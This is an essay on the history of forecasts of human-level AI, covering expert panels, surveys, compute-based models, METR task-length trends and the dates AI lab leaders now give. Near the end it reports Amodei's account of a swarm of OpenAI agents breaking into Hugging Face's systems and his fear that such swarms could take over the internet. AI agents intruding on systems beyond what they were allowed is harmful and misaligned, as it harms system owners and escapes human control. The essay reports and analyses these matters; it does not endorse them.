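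Legg's side has done well, and as a founder he has some reason to remember more scorn than he met. He doesn't name the people who rolled their eyes, but he does name Hinton and Bengio, either of whom could have contradicted him. The date he predicted does not depend on his memory, because he gave it in print in 2011. He has kept to it since, but The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that his 50% for 2028 now refers to "minimal AGI", a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which includes the most exceptional human achievements, three to six years after that.

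Legg's account supports the idea that colleagues punished interest in AGI, at least around 2010. It isn't evidence about the 1970s, when he was a small child. The evidence for that decade is much thinner and consists largely of remarks like Charniak's to Schank. His interviews also show how a company can end up with staff who can bear to discuss AGI, by asking applicants about it before hiring them. One of the few places where a researcher could name a date for human-level AI without embarrassment was an organisation whose founders already had a date in mind.

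### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 AAAI, by then called the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, asked a group of leading researchers to consider "the nature and timing of potential AI successes", including the prospect of machines with human-level abilities. They usually avoided this subject. The 25 people listed as participants in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* include David Waltz, who had published one of the few forecasts from the quiet years.

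The panel talked by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that the members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They gave no dates or probabilities, although timing had been part of the assignment.

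The chairs did offer reasons. Molecular biologists had met urgently at Asilomar in 1975 because they had recently learned to modify genetic material and had halted some of their own research. AI researchers faced no such urgency. Their field had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI scientists openly called its pace somewhat disappointing. The panel also thought futurists and the public focused on utopia and catastrophe and overlooked nearer problems. It wanted more work on privacy, malware that could learn about its victims, and liability when an automated system made a costly mistake.

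These are good reasons to think human-level AI was not close, but weaker reasons to tell people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", as the panel wanted to do. Some members also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and find out how likely the different versions were, and the panel was in a poor position to announce the answer before that research was done. But the announcement was safe, as "not for centuries" had been, because a claim of low likelihood without a number or a year is almost impossible to prove wrong. The members may also have believed it. Horvitz and Selman wrote that the radical views frightened people, so they may have seen reassuring the public as a duty.

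### The 2016 study and Russell's charge

In Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Eric Horvitz traces Stanford's project of the same name to the 2008–09 AAAI panel. The project is meant to assess the field regularly for a century. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) was its first report. Five of the 17 authors had been on the AAAI panel, so this report and the panel's are not independent samples of expert opinion.

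The second was blunter. According to AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The study also gave a technical reason to expect slow progress towards general AI. The blog post *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* quotes the panel as writing that each application typically takes years of specialised research and "careful, unique construction". If so, building ten applications does little to help researchers build an eleventh, let alone a machine that can do everything. This was a fair description of most AI in 2016, but it fits the large language models of the 2020s poorly, since a single one can translate, write programs and answer legal questions.

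The sentence about robots annoyed Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that much of the field had learned from. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, published in October 2019, he accused AI researchers of putting a great deal of effort into "various forms of denial". As far as he knew, the 2016 study was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He compared them to cancer biologists who announce they have always known there will never be a cure. He wrote that the study gave no arguments for the claim, and he suspected that the main reason for it was tribalism, an instinct to "circle the wagons" against attacks on AI.

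Russell was reading a lot into one sentence. The panel was contrasting real AI with the films, and it said "probably". A race of superhuman robots is also much more than one machine that can do what a person can. But he is right that needing years of specialised research for each application is a reason to expect human-level AI late, and does not show that it is impossible.

His explanation of the motive is a guess about what other people were thinking, and he made it while publishing a book that argued against them. He quotes Oren Etzioni, who was on both panels, likening people worried about AI to the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Another of his examples is Mark Zuckerberg, who had said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars. Both men were answering people who called AI dangerous, and neither was discussing a date, so their remarks are evidence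 of defensiveness about risk more than of silence about timelines.

By the 2010s, predictions of when human-level AI would arrive had become hard to separate from the argument over whether it would be a disaster. Anyone who said it might arrive in twenty years seemed to be taking a side, which gave a cautious researcher one more reason to say nothing. Andrew Ng, another member of the AAAI panel, compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars", which implied that it was far off without committing him to a year. Russell's reply, which holds even if Ng was right that it is far off, was that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work.

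### Perhaps they did not know

Many researchers may have had no date in mind to hold back. In 1977 John McCarthy said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and nobody can schedule breakthroughs of that kind. Claude Shannon had already complained in 1963 that prophets extend past trends in a straight line when technology grows exponentially, and that they predict faster trains because they cannot foresee the aeroplane. A person who takes both points seriously will not name a year, regardless of how others would react.

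The few forecasts of the 1970s and 1980s fit this explanation rather well. Moravec and Waltz calculated their dates by estimating when computers would match the power of the human brain. Researchers who thought human-level AI still required a new idea had no such basis for calculating a date.

Others thought human-level AI was too far off to be worth predicting a date for. Crevier wrote that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine "seemed no closer than at the end of the 1960s". Nils Nilsson said the field had turned to expert programs during that decade partly because general systems were hard to build. Many people polled in 1972 expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years, so they had nothing urgent to publish.

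But the same poll suggests that researchers weren't silent only because they had no idea when human-level AI would arrive or thought it was far off. Over a quarter of those who answered expected it within twenty years, which is 17 or 18 people, depending on how many of the 67 polled answered the question. AI Impacts' collection contains only six public forecasts from before 1980. Even if it missed several, quite a few researchers must have held short timelines without publishing them. Schank made his ten-year promise in conversation, and Lighthill's correspondents wrote about their hopes for the 1980s in letters. They would not have written such letters if they had no idea what to expect, so at least some researchers were saying things in private that they would not publish.

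Career interests may have shaped what researchers believed as well as what they said. Hoskins (2023), in *Why AI experts' jobs are always decades from being automated*, argues that academics predict AGI is far away because a nearer date would make their work irrelevant. If enlarging existing models is enough to reach AGI, he argues, most of the theories they built their careers on were unnecessary. He adds that few academics can use the newest systems before release, and that those who trained when neural networks barely worked expect progress to stay slow. Hoskins offers no data, and a similar argument could be made about AI companies, which have an interest in predicting that AGI is near. His argument also fits the 2020s far better than the 1970s, when no single method threatened to make the others pointless.

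When a researcher declines to give a date, outsiders can't easily tell whether they are being cautious or really don't know. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson anticipated this suspicion when he asked how much of human thinking a few more orders of magnitude of computing power might reproduce. He wrote that he did not know, and that he did not mean "I basically know but am being coy". There is no reason to doubt him, and many researchers in earlier decades could probably have said the same.

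### Keeping short timelines secret

In the 2010s, some people who thought human-level AI might be both near and dangerous had a new reason to stay silent, which had little to do with their own reputations. If they said what they thought, companies and governments might hear that it was near, ignore the danger, and start racing to build it.

Successful secrecy leaves little evidence, but one person has recalled a private talk in 2018 hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy consulted on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that if they were open about it, others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that the risk was high. The person who recalled the talk did not feel free to name the hosts, so the account rests on a single memory.

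Slow work can look like secrecy. Two months after the release of ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy published a report on how quickly AI might go from useful to overwhelming. Someone who worked on the report's engineering says that the basic model existed by December 2021, and that the report's author, Tom Davidson, spent the following year adding features, answering comments and checking the results. That would explain the timing without supposing that the organisation had waited until such ideas were respectable. Some of the people most frightened of AI also spoke openly. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky made a public bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030.

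If many people did hide short timelines, public forecasts from those years will be later than informed people really expected. The desire for attention pushes public forecasts earlier. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so we cannot assume they cancel out.

Fear of a race came far too late to explain the silence of the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers then did not treat international competition as a reason for discretion. Edward Feigenbaum, for example, advertised a race with Japan because it helped raise money.

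## How forecasting returned through surveys and trend extrapolation

A forecaster who doesn't know how to build human-level AI can still estimate how much computing the brain does and when computers will match it. Hans Moravec, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil dated human-level AI roughly this way in the 1980s and 1990s, when most AI researchers were not naming dates. Surveys in the 2000s then brought mainstream researchers back into forecasting, though they answered anonymously and mostly gave probabilities.

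### Computing power and the brain

Moravec made such an estimate in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and a clearer one in a 1998 article, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* He started the 1998 estimate with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood the retina fairly well, and roboticists had written vision programs that did a similar job, so he could compare the retina with those programs directly.

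The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each of these detections. A computer that did the retina's work would therefore have to run 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size, a computer would need 100,000 × 1,000 = 100 million MIPS to match the whole brain.

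Moravec estimated that the computers available to AI and robotics programs in 1998 ran at about 500 MIPS. To match the human brain, they had to become 200,000 times faster, which takes between 17 and 18 doublings. If speed doubled every year, cheap machines would reach that speed around 2016, and if it doubled every 18 months, around 2024. Moravec himself predicted the 2020s.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between its nerve cells. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 20 million billion calculations a second. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, but if computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months, it delays the predicted date by only 8 to 11 years. If the trend holds, a forecast can still be roughly right even when its estimate of the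 brain is far off.

Software is a much bigger weakness of the method. A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program that makes it think, and neither calculation includes the time needed to write one. Moravec expected the programs to follow, because AI performance had tended to improve at the same pace as the machines available to researchers. Kurzweil expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge talks to it by text and can't tell it from a person. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 on this prediction.

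Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He based this largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He also cited the writer Charles Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Because those earlier forecasts had failed, Vinge gave fixed dates so that his own deadline wouldn't move later as time passed, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

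Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes the pattern later known as Platt's law, in which forecasters always put advanced AI about thirty years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested a similar pattern, in which the predicted wait is 15 to 25 years.

### Polls of people at conferences

In 2006 researchers returned to Dartmouth for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that launched the field, and 123 of them answered a poll on the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said it would take more than 50 years, another fifty said never, and only nine expected it within 25 years. The median answer was later than 2056, which was more pessimistic than in a 1972 poll, when most respondents expected human-level AI within 50 years. But because the 2006 question asked about "every other aspect" of intelligence, someone who thought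 a machine could do any job but doubted that it could be conscious might reasonably have answered "never".

Three years later Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence and published the results in *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011). They asked when AI would reach milestones that included passing the Turing test and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize, with dates at several levels of confidence. The median date for a 50% chance of passing the Turing test was about 2040.

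The difference between "more than 50 years or never" and "31 years" mostly reflects who was surveyed. People who go to an AGI conference already think the subject is worth their time. Neither group was a random sample of AI researchers, so we would learn little about either from a response rate.

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reported a survey they had run in 2012 and 2013 and first published in 2016. They invited 549 people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, AGI conferences, the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 (31%) replied. Müller and Bostrom asked them when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

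The response rate was 65% at the AGI conferences, 29% among the most-cited authors and 10% in the Greek association, so the AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers. Its median date for a 50% chance was 2040, the same as the overall figure, while the most-cited authors gave 2050. The 2050 date is probably the better guide to what leading AI researchers thought in 2013, although it comes from only 29 people.

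### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts avoided this problem in 2016 by sending a survey to everyone who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two main machine learning conferences. She repeated the survey in 2022. In 2023 she and her colleagues expanded it to four more conferences and journals, and they ran it again in December 2024. The wording hardly changed, so these surveys are the best record of how opinion in the field has moved.

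| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025) gives the dates of the first three surveys. AI Impacts released the results of the fourth only in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

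In 2016 the typical forecast for a machine that could do every task was 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 the forecast was 18 years. The predicted date therefore moved earlier, whereas under Platt's law, by which forecasters always say "thirty years", it would have moved eight years later. Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time.

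Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel, and 32 of these questions were the same in 2022 and 2023. The predicted dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, while the predicted date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. Most of the individual tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the respondents don't seem to have worked out the date for every task from their dates for particular ones.

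Each date in the table is the year in which the respondents' average probability reaches 50%, rather than an ordinary median. Each respondent supplies three points, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The analysts fit a smooth curve through each person's points, then average the curves. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 5%, the pooled figure is 45%, whereas the median is 40%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

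Averaging also hides disagreement. The margin of error around the pooled curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 only because four times as many people answered, even though their individual opinions were no closer together.

### Who did not answer

A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that 85% of those invited had not taken part, and that researchers who don't worry about AI were probably less likely to open the survey. AI Impacts replies in its methods *FAQ* that surveys with more than 20,000 invitations typically have response rates of about 10%, and that a similar survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who began the survey, 95% reached the last page, so few can have quit because the questions annoyed them.

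The known gaps in the sample would mostly make the forecast dates too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier than others did, but were less likely to reply. Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because these companies publish less and less in the venues where AI Impacts collects addresses.

It is unknown how much those people would change the result, but their views may differ a lot from everyone else's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Neither group is a sample of AI researchers,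 and staff at a company that sells AI have a stake in its progress.

### "Every task" and "every occupation"

The last two columns of the table look like answers to the same question. The task version asked when HLMI, which covers every task, would arrive. The occupation version asked when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both told respondents to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human matters in itself, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

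An occupation is a collection of tasks, or perhaps one large task, so a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the surveys it was 75 years later in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. They mention that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Fear of wars or plagues could therefore account for some of the difference, but hardly for all seventy years. Respondents who got the question about occupations had also first given dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate may well have led them to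 give later dates than respondents who had only read the words "every task".

Alexander compares the result to a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported letting gays serve in the military than letting homosexuals serve. People with no settled view make one up when asked, and small changes in wording can change their answer a lot. Many of the AI researchers surveyed had spent their careers on computer vision or robot arms and may never have considered the question.

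The way a survey asks for a probability also affects the answer. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. A person with a definite opinion would give consistent answers to both versions, but the first half put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away and the other half put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

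Respondents also gave a third estimate indirectly. They said how long they had worked in their part of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If a field has gone a third of the way in ten years, it needs another twenty at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years for a respondent's own field. This is much closer to the answers about tasks than to the answers about occupations, which suggests that the later dates for occupations are the outliers. However, the projection is for human-level performance in each field separately, not for a single machine that can do everything.

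### What the new format changed

Respondents to these surveys take almost no personal risk because their colleagues never see their answers, and AI Impacts has paid them about $50. The old public forecasts came from researchers who volunteered them, which made the predicted dates so early. Surveys that contact everyone on a list weaken this selection effect.

Explicit definitions removed some old confusions. Readers still argue over whether Simon in 1960 was predicting what machines would be able to do or what businesses would use them for. Grace and colleagues settle this for their respondents by specifying what machines must be able to do, at what price, and that they need not be adopted. The occupation question shows that clear definitions don't guarantee consistent forecasts, since both definitions are clear and they still produce dates decades apart.

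Probabilities let people express doubt without giving a range as wide as "five to 500 years". The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so it covers both the near and the distant future. But a single forecast of this kind can hardly be proved wrong, since a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 is also consistent with no HLMI by then. Checking such forecasts requires many of them, so that one can see whether about half of the things given a 50% chance happen.

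Most of the reasons researchers give for designing the surveys this way do not involve Simon and Minsky. AI Impacts says it asks questions in several ways because earlier rounds showed that wording affects the answers, and it keeps the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views. Müller and Bostrom come closer to responding to the earlier predictions. They say that AI predictions have often been inaccurate and tend to cluster around 25 years ahead. They also deliberately avoided the phrase "human-level" and coined a new term without existing associations, "high-level machine intelligence", but they do not say that they chose probabilities for the same reason.

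Grace also argues that such answers are worth collecting, though she sees little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable. Governments already act on guesses about AI, she says, and the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

### Tournaments and panels

Forecasting researchers had meanwhile found that some people, whom they called superforecasters, were unusually good at predicting political and economic events a year or so ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute invited 80 of them, with 89 experts on AI and other catastrophic risks, to spend four months on long-range questions. They worked in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and could win prizes for good explanations. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the results.

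One question asked when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined judge, answer questions from many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Another question avoided defining AGI by asking when Nick Bostrom would declare that it existed. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% by 2030 and about 21% by 2050.

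A follow-up survey, without the prizes or the teamwork, produced very different results. This time AGI meant AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, or an equally profound change, and the superforecasters gave it only a 13% chance by 2070. They may have thought this much harder than passing four tests, and it probably is. But about 38% of them also agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, while only about 26% gave it even odds by 2070, so the wording of the questions evidently affected their answers too.

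The same institute now runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. In June 2026 the institute reported the panel's latest AGI forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster gave 2047.

These figures, including the median date of 2050, are conditional on most panelists agreeing that AGI exists before 2100. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so their answers imply a chance of roughly 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050, and the date at which AGI becomes more likely than not is some years later. The definition is also demanding, since AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. AI Impacts includes physical work in its question but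 sets no such percentile, so the eight-year gap between 2042 and 2050 is not an exact measure of disagreement.

Asking forecasters to predict what panelists will agree on can settle a question that has no objective test, but it can also mislead. A reader pointed out an example in a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel. One question asked respondents to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios in 2030: slow, moderate or rapid progress. The institute had reported the answers as probabilities, but someone who is certain that 30% of panelists will choose "rapid" has not given rapid progress a 30% chance. The institute had already agreed to correct how it described these figures after the same reader raised an earlier objection.

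Under a looser definition, researchers may judge that AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said it already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. The sample is small and its response rate unclear, but the result still contrasts with an expert panel's forecast from the same year, which put AGI in 2050.

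### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and gain or lose points depending on their accuracy. When it combines forecasts, it gives more weight to people with good records. Two of its most popular questions are about general AI systems. Both require a system to pass a Turing test and explain its choices. The easier one also requires it to pass a school-leaving exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play a video game. The harder one requires it to answer questions on any subject at an expert level, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview and assemble a Lego set.

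According to Hadshar, the median dates at the end of October 2022 were 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one. In Metaculus's own list of questions from July 2026, they were August 2028 and October 2032. The median for the harder question had moved about eight years earlier, while the median for the easier one had hardly changed. Forecasters already expected the easier system in 2028 a month before ChatGPT appeared.

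The gap between the two dates has shrunk from about twelve years to four. Forecasters seem to expect that once a system can pass the first set of tests, the rest will follow quickly. Unlike respondents to an anonymous survey, they have also attached their names, or at least their usernames and scores, to a date.

### Cotra's compute model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, revived Moravec's comparison with the brain in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, software that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a lower bar than HLMI, because machines that work alongside people could qualify.

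Moravec had asked how fast a computer must run to match a brain. Modern neural networks must first be trained, which takes vastly more computation than running them for a moment, so Cotra estimated the total number of calculations needed to train a transformative system. Her lowest estimate, 10^24, was the number a human brain performs while growing up and learning, assuming about 10^15 calculations a second for about a billion seconds (32 years). Her highest, 10^41, counted the calculations performed by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. Four estimates in between were based on how much training neural networks seem to need as they get larger.

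Cotra weighted each estimate by how plausible she found it. She then projected how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation required, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much someone would be willing to spend. In her model, the chance that at least one developer could afford the training was about 8% in 2030, 46% in 2050 and 78% in 2100. She thought these figures were too high for the first few years, when other obstacles would remain, and too low for the distant future, when people might have found a different route. Her median estimate was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

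Cotra's estimates range from 10^24 to 10^41, which weakens the brain comparison. Kurzweil's and Moravec's estimates differed by fewer than eight doublings, while Cotra's extremes are more than 56 doublings apart, a gap that would take between 56 and 85 years to cover at the same pace.

Cotra's other assumptions matter nearly as much. The Forecasting Research Institute replaced some of the model's inputs with its superforecasters' predictions but kept her estimates of the training requirement. The chance for 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median date moved to about 2080. The entire thirty-year difference came from inputs such as how fast prices would fall and budgets would grow. A model has an advantage over a bare date because two people who disagree can find the assumption that divides them, and some assumptions, like the price of a chip, can be checked long before 2050.

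### Extrapolating from task length

More recent forecasters often ignore the brain and extrapolate from what AI systems can already do. They most often use measurements from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A horizon of one hour means the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour, however long the model takes.

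METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late that year. Horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected its method, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Several later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

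METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would double almost seven times in the 27 months to mid-2028 and reach about 1,700 hours, or ten months of full-time work. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach only about six weeks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites "tentative extrapolations" of recent trends in which AI would be doing months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, which agrees with the faster pace.

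METR's tasks are no longer hard enough to show whether the trend is holding. In May 2026, METR said it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current set. The most recent point on the trend line is therefore a minimum, and a forecaster who starts from it does not know how much longer the model's actual horizon was. Building longer tasks is slow and expensive because a skilled person has to spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes a human.

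The other difficulty is deciding how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as human-level. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite way to score the result, but much paid work has neither. An engineer with ten years at a company knows things that nobody has written into a task description. In 1958, Newell, Shaw and Simon thought they needed "only moderate extrapolation" from puzzles, but the extrapolation failed because the puzzles were unlike the rest of thinking. METR's tasks are much closer to real jobs than the puzzles were, but they still cover only a selection of the work people do.

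In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander weighs METR's trend against other considerations. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. METR's trend alone would put AGI near the early end of that range. He allows for later dates because AI might need a kind of continuous learning that it lacks, or because the supply of computing might run short around 2028. AGI might also come sooner if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. He regards this speed-up as one of the biggest gaps in his thinking, and says he doubts that anybody else knows how fast it would go.

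The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has tried to model that feedback and publishes new dates several times a year. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the project's November 2026 update, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

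## Why laboratory leaders and senior researchers name dates again

In an interview that the New York Times published on 1 May 2023, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, said he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer did. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. He told an audience in Cambridge that he had "suddenly changed" his mind a few months earlier, though according to the New Statesman he still couldn't take it seriously "emotionally".

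In April 2025 Hinton told CBS that superintelligent AI might be 4 to 19 years away, with a good chance of arriving within ten. The unusual range looks like an older estimate of 5 to 20 years minus the year that had passed, which would mean his predicted dates had not changed. PPC Land, however, calls the estimate a significant acceleration since March 2023.

Hinton's change of mind carried weight because he and Yoshua Bengio had once held the opposite view, at least as Shane Legg remembers it. In September 2026 both men and 20 co-authors signed *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, urging governments to prepare for one. One of the co-authors was Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2008–09.

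### The dates on record

OpenAI has given the most exact dates. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have AI that could do research at an intern's level by September 2026, and more advanced AI researchers by March 2028. The Information singled out the prediction for being so specific. According to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025), the 2028 system should handle entire research projects.

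On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Interns need help too, so the claim may be fair, but OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged for itself whether it had been met.

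OpenAI's date for an automated researcher, March 2028, is a target as well as a forecast. A company can move staff and computers towards a target, and can later decide how generously to judge whether the target was met. The automated researcher OpenAI describes would still work under human supervision.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a forecast about a harder milestone, a frontier model that can train its own successor with no human involved. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) puts the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at about 60%, and says he would give 30% for 2027 if pressed.

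Clark's case rests mostly on public tests of the skills that AI research needs. In one of them, CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce a research paper's results using the paper's code. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up the training of a small language model. A person could make the training four times faster in four to eight hours. Anthropic's models made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. They did worse at improving small models through further training, achieving about half the improvement that human researchers had.

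Clark admits that all such tests have flaws and asks readers to look at the overall trend. He thinks AI mostly advances through unglamorous engineering, in which people enlarge a system, see what breaks and fix it, so even an uncreative machine could advance the field a long way. His main doubt is whether AI can produce original ideas. Mathematicians who tried a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős got 13 solutions and thought one of them interesting. OpenAI has since claimed that one of its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the motion of fluids, so his doubt may have weakened.

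Clark also wrote that if no model can do this by the end of 2028, he will think the current approach has some fundamental deficiency and people will have to invent a way past it. A 60% forecast can fail without having been a bad one, but Clark has at least given a date for checking his. His company, Anthropic, has been a little more guarded. In *When AI builds itself*, it expects that AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks, if the present trend continues.

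Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been less definite about dates. In January 2026 he suggested that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might be only about two years away. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought this was perhaps his most explicit date. By September he was more worried. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and he feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

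Amodei attaches no probability to the swarm he fears, so his warning doesn't show that he thinks it likely. But elsewhere in the essay he believes that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. A year or two would matter much less to someone who expected those levels in 2045, which suggests that he expects them much sooner.

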